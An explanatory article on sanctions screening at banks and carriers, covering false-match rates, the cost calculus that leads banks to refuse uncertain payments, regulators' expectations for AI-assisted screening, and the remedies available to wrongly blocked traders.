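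Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has firmer data on how rare true matches are. In its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), 95% of the firms that reported screening had found no true match among their clients since 2022, and 98% had found none among payments. Some of those firms may have had few alerts, so these figures don't show how often alerts are false. But an analyst at such a firm could work for years without seeing a true match, which is likely to encourage the cry-wolf effect seen in airport screeners.

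The delay also matters to traders. Just under half of the firms closed payment alerts within one working day on average, and about a fifth took three to five days. But rushing the review carries risks. At one bank, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped the required escalation and missed links between salary payments and ships connected to sanctioned people.

### Why a bank refuses when unsure

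Under strict liability, American and British authorities can fine a firm for breaching financial sanctions even if it did not know it was dealing with a sanctioned party. Foot Anstey's *Financial Conduct Authority sets out its expectations for sanctions systems and controls* points out that a British firm may also face criminal liability for failing to report a breach it has a duty to report. A firm faces no comparable penalty for stopping a legitimate payment.

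A bank that considers only its own money should release a payment if

*F > p × L*

where *F* is what it earns from the payment, *p* is the chance that the match is true, and *L* is what it would lose by paying a sanctioned party. Suppose the bank earns $200 from the lamp payment and would lose $500,000 in fines and legal costs. It should release the payment only if the chance of a true match is below 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. The analyst might be able to get the chance that low by studying the factory's ownership records, but if that costs $300, the bank saves money by refusing straight away.

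This calculation leaves out the lamp company's loss, even if it is $40,000. For the bank, a large importer that brings in $50,000 a year in fees is worth an hour of an analyst's time. So two companies can trigger the same alert, and only the one that earns the bank more gets a meaningful review.

Strict liability doesn't always lead to refusals, because the analyst's incentives can differ from the bank's. An analyst with a quota of alerts may close them too quickly, as happened at the bank that missed the ships. Refusal can also be risky for the bank. In another case from the FCA, a payment came back to a bank shortly after the original sender became subject to sanctions. The bank returned the money to the sender when it should have frozen it.

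Regulators now expect banks to use AI in this work, and they hold the banks responsible for it. Raymond Chan of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, said that AI now sometimes makes decisions, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). He said the HKMA would never accept a bank's excuse that a machine had caused problems with its controls. After a review of sanctions screening, the HKMA called for explainable logic and quality checks in *Regulatory feedback and updates* (2026). It also planned a workshop on AI agents for June (HKMA, 2026).

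None of these statements requires a person to decide every alert. Human analysts haven't always reviewed alerts well either. HKMA (2025) found that banks had closed some alerts about suspicious transactions without enough justification or analysis. The bigger problem for traders is that regulators mostly look for missed matches. The FCA's examples of poor practice include outdated lists, weak testing and late escalation, but not wrongly turning away an honest customer. A bank that trains software to satisfy its regulator therefore has little reason to count such refusals as errors.

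### What a wrongly blocked trader can do

The cheapest remedy is to send the bank evidence that the factory is not the sanctioned company, such as its registration number and the names of its owners. In the EU, the Payment Services Directive requires a bank that refuses a payment order to tell the customer. If possible, the bank must also give its reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake. These rules cover companies, so the lamp importer in Rotterdam could use them. They don't apply if another law forbids disclosure, which may be the case when the bank suspects money laundering.

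Government procedures mostly help people who really are on a sanctions list. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) has published a guide to applying for a licence or for removal from a list (OFAC, 2026). It also planned an online portal for removal requests, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury's OFAC Goes Digital* (2026). The lamp factory can't ask for removal because it was never on the list. If an American bank has frozen the payment through mistaken identity, US rules let the importer ask OFAC to release the money. They offer no such procedure when the bank simply declines to make the payment.

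Private lists are harder to challenge. The FCA found that banks and their software suppliers add companies they suspect to their own lists. This can stop real evasion. One bank listed a logistics company after discovering it had hidden the Russian destination of controlled goods. But an honest company may never learn it is on such a list, and no public body is responsible for removing it.

Suing the bank is difficult too. Banks' contracts often let them refuse payments that raise sanctions concerns. American law protects firms that act in good faith to comply with sanctions, and British law protects those that reasonably believe they are complying. The lamp importer would have to challenge the bank's reasons, probably without having seen the alert. A small British company can instead complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and can order compensation, though it can't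 make a bank break sanctions law.

The rules for challenging a customs decision are clearer than those for challenging a company's. The importer can usually get reasons, appeal by a set deadline and eventually ask a court to release the goods or refund the duty. A trader's one advantage in a dispute with a company is that it can switch to a competitor. Poston's shipments through FedEx and DHL arrived during the weeks when UPS was holding his packages, and he moved almost all his business to FedEx.

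Changing banks may not help the lamp importer, because another bank that uses the same lists and similar software will find the factory's name just as suspicious. The FCA also found errors in the sanctions lists that outside suppliers provide, so one supplier's mistake could affect customers at many banks.

Traders could get many of these mistakes fixed without a full hearing. A carrier could give the sender a specific reason, the name of someone who can change the decision, and a few days to reply before it destroys anything. Poston had already sent the form UPS wanted, so a person who looked for it might have saved the packages. Banks could do the same for most refused payments, except where the law forbids them to explain. They have little financial reason to do so for small customers, so regulators would probably have to require it.
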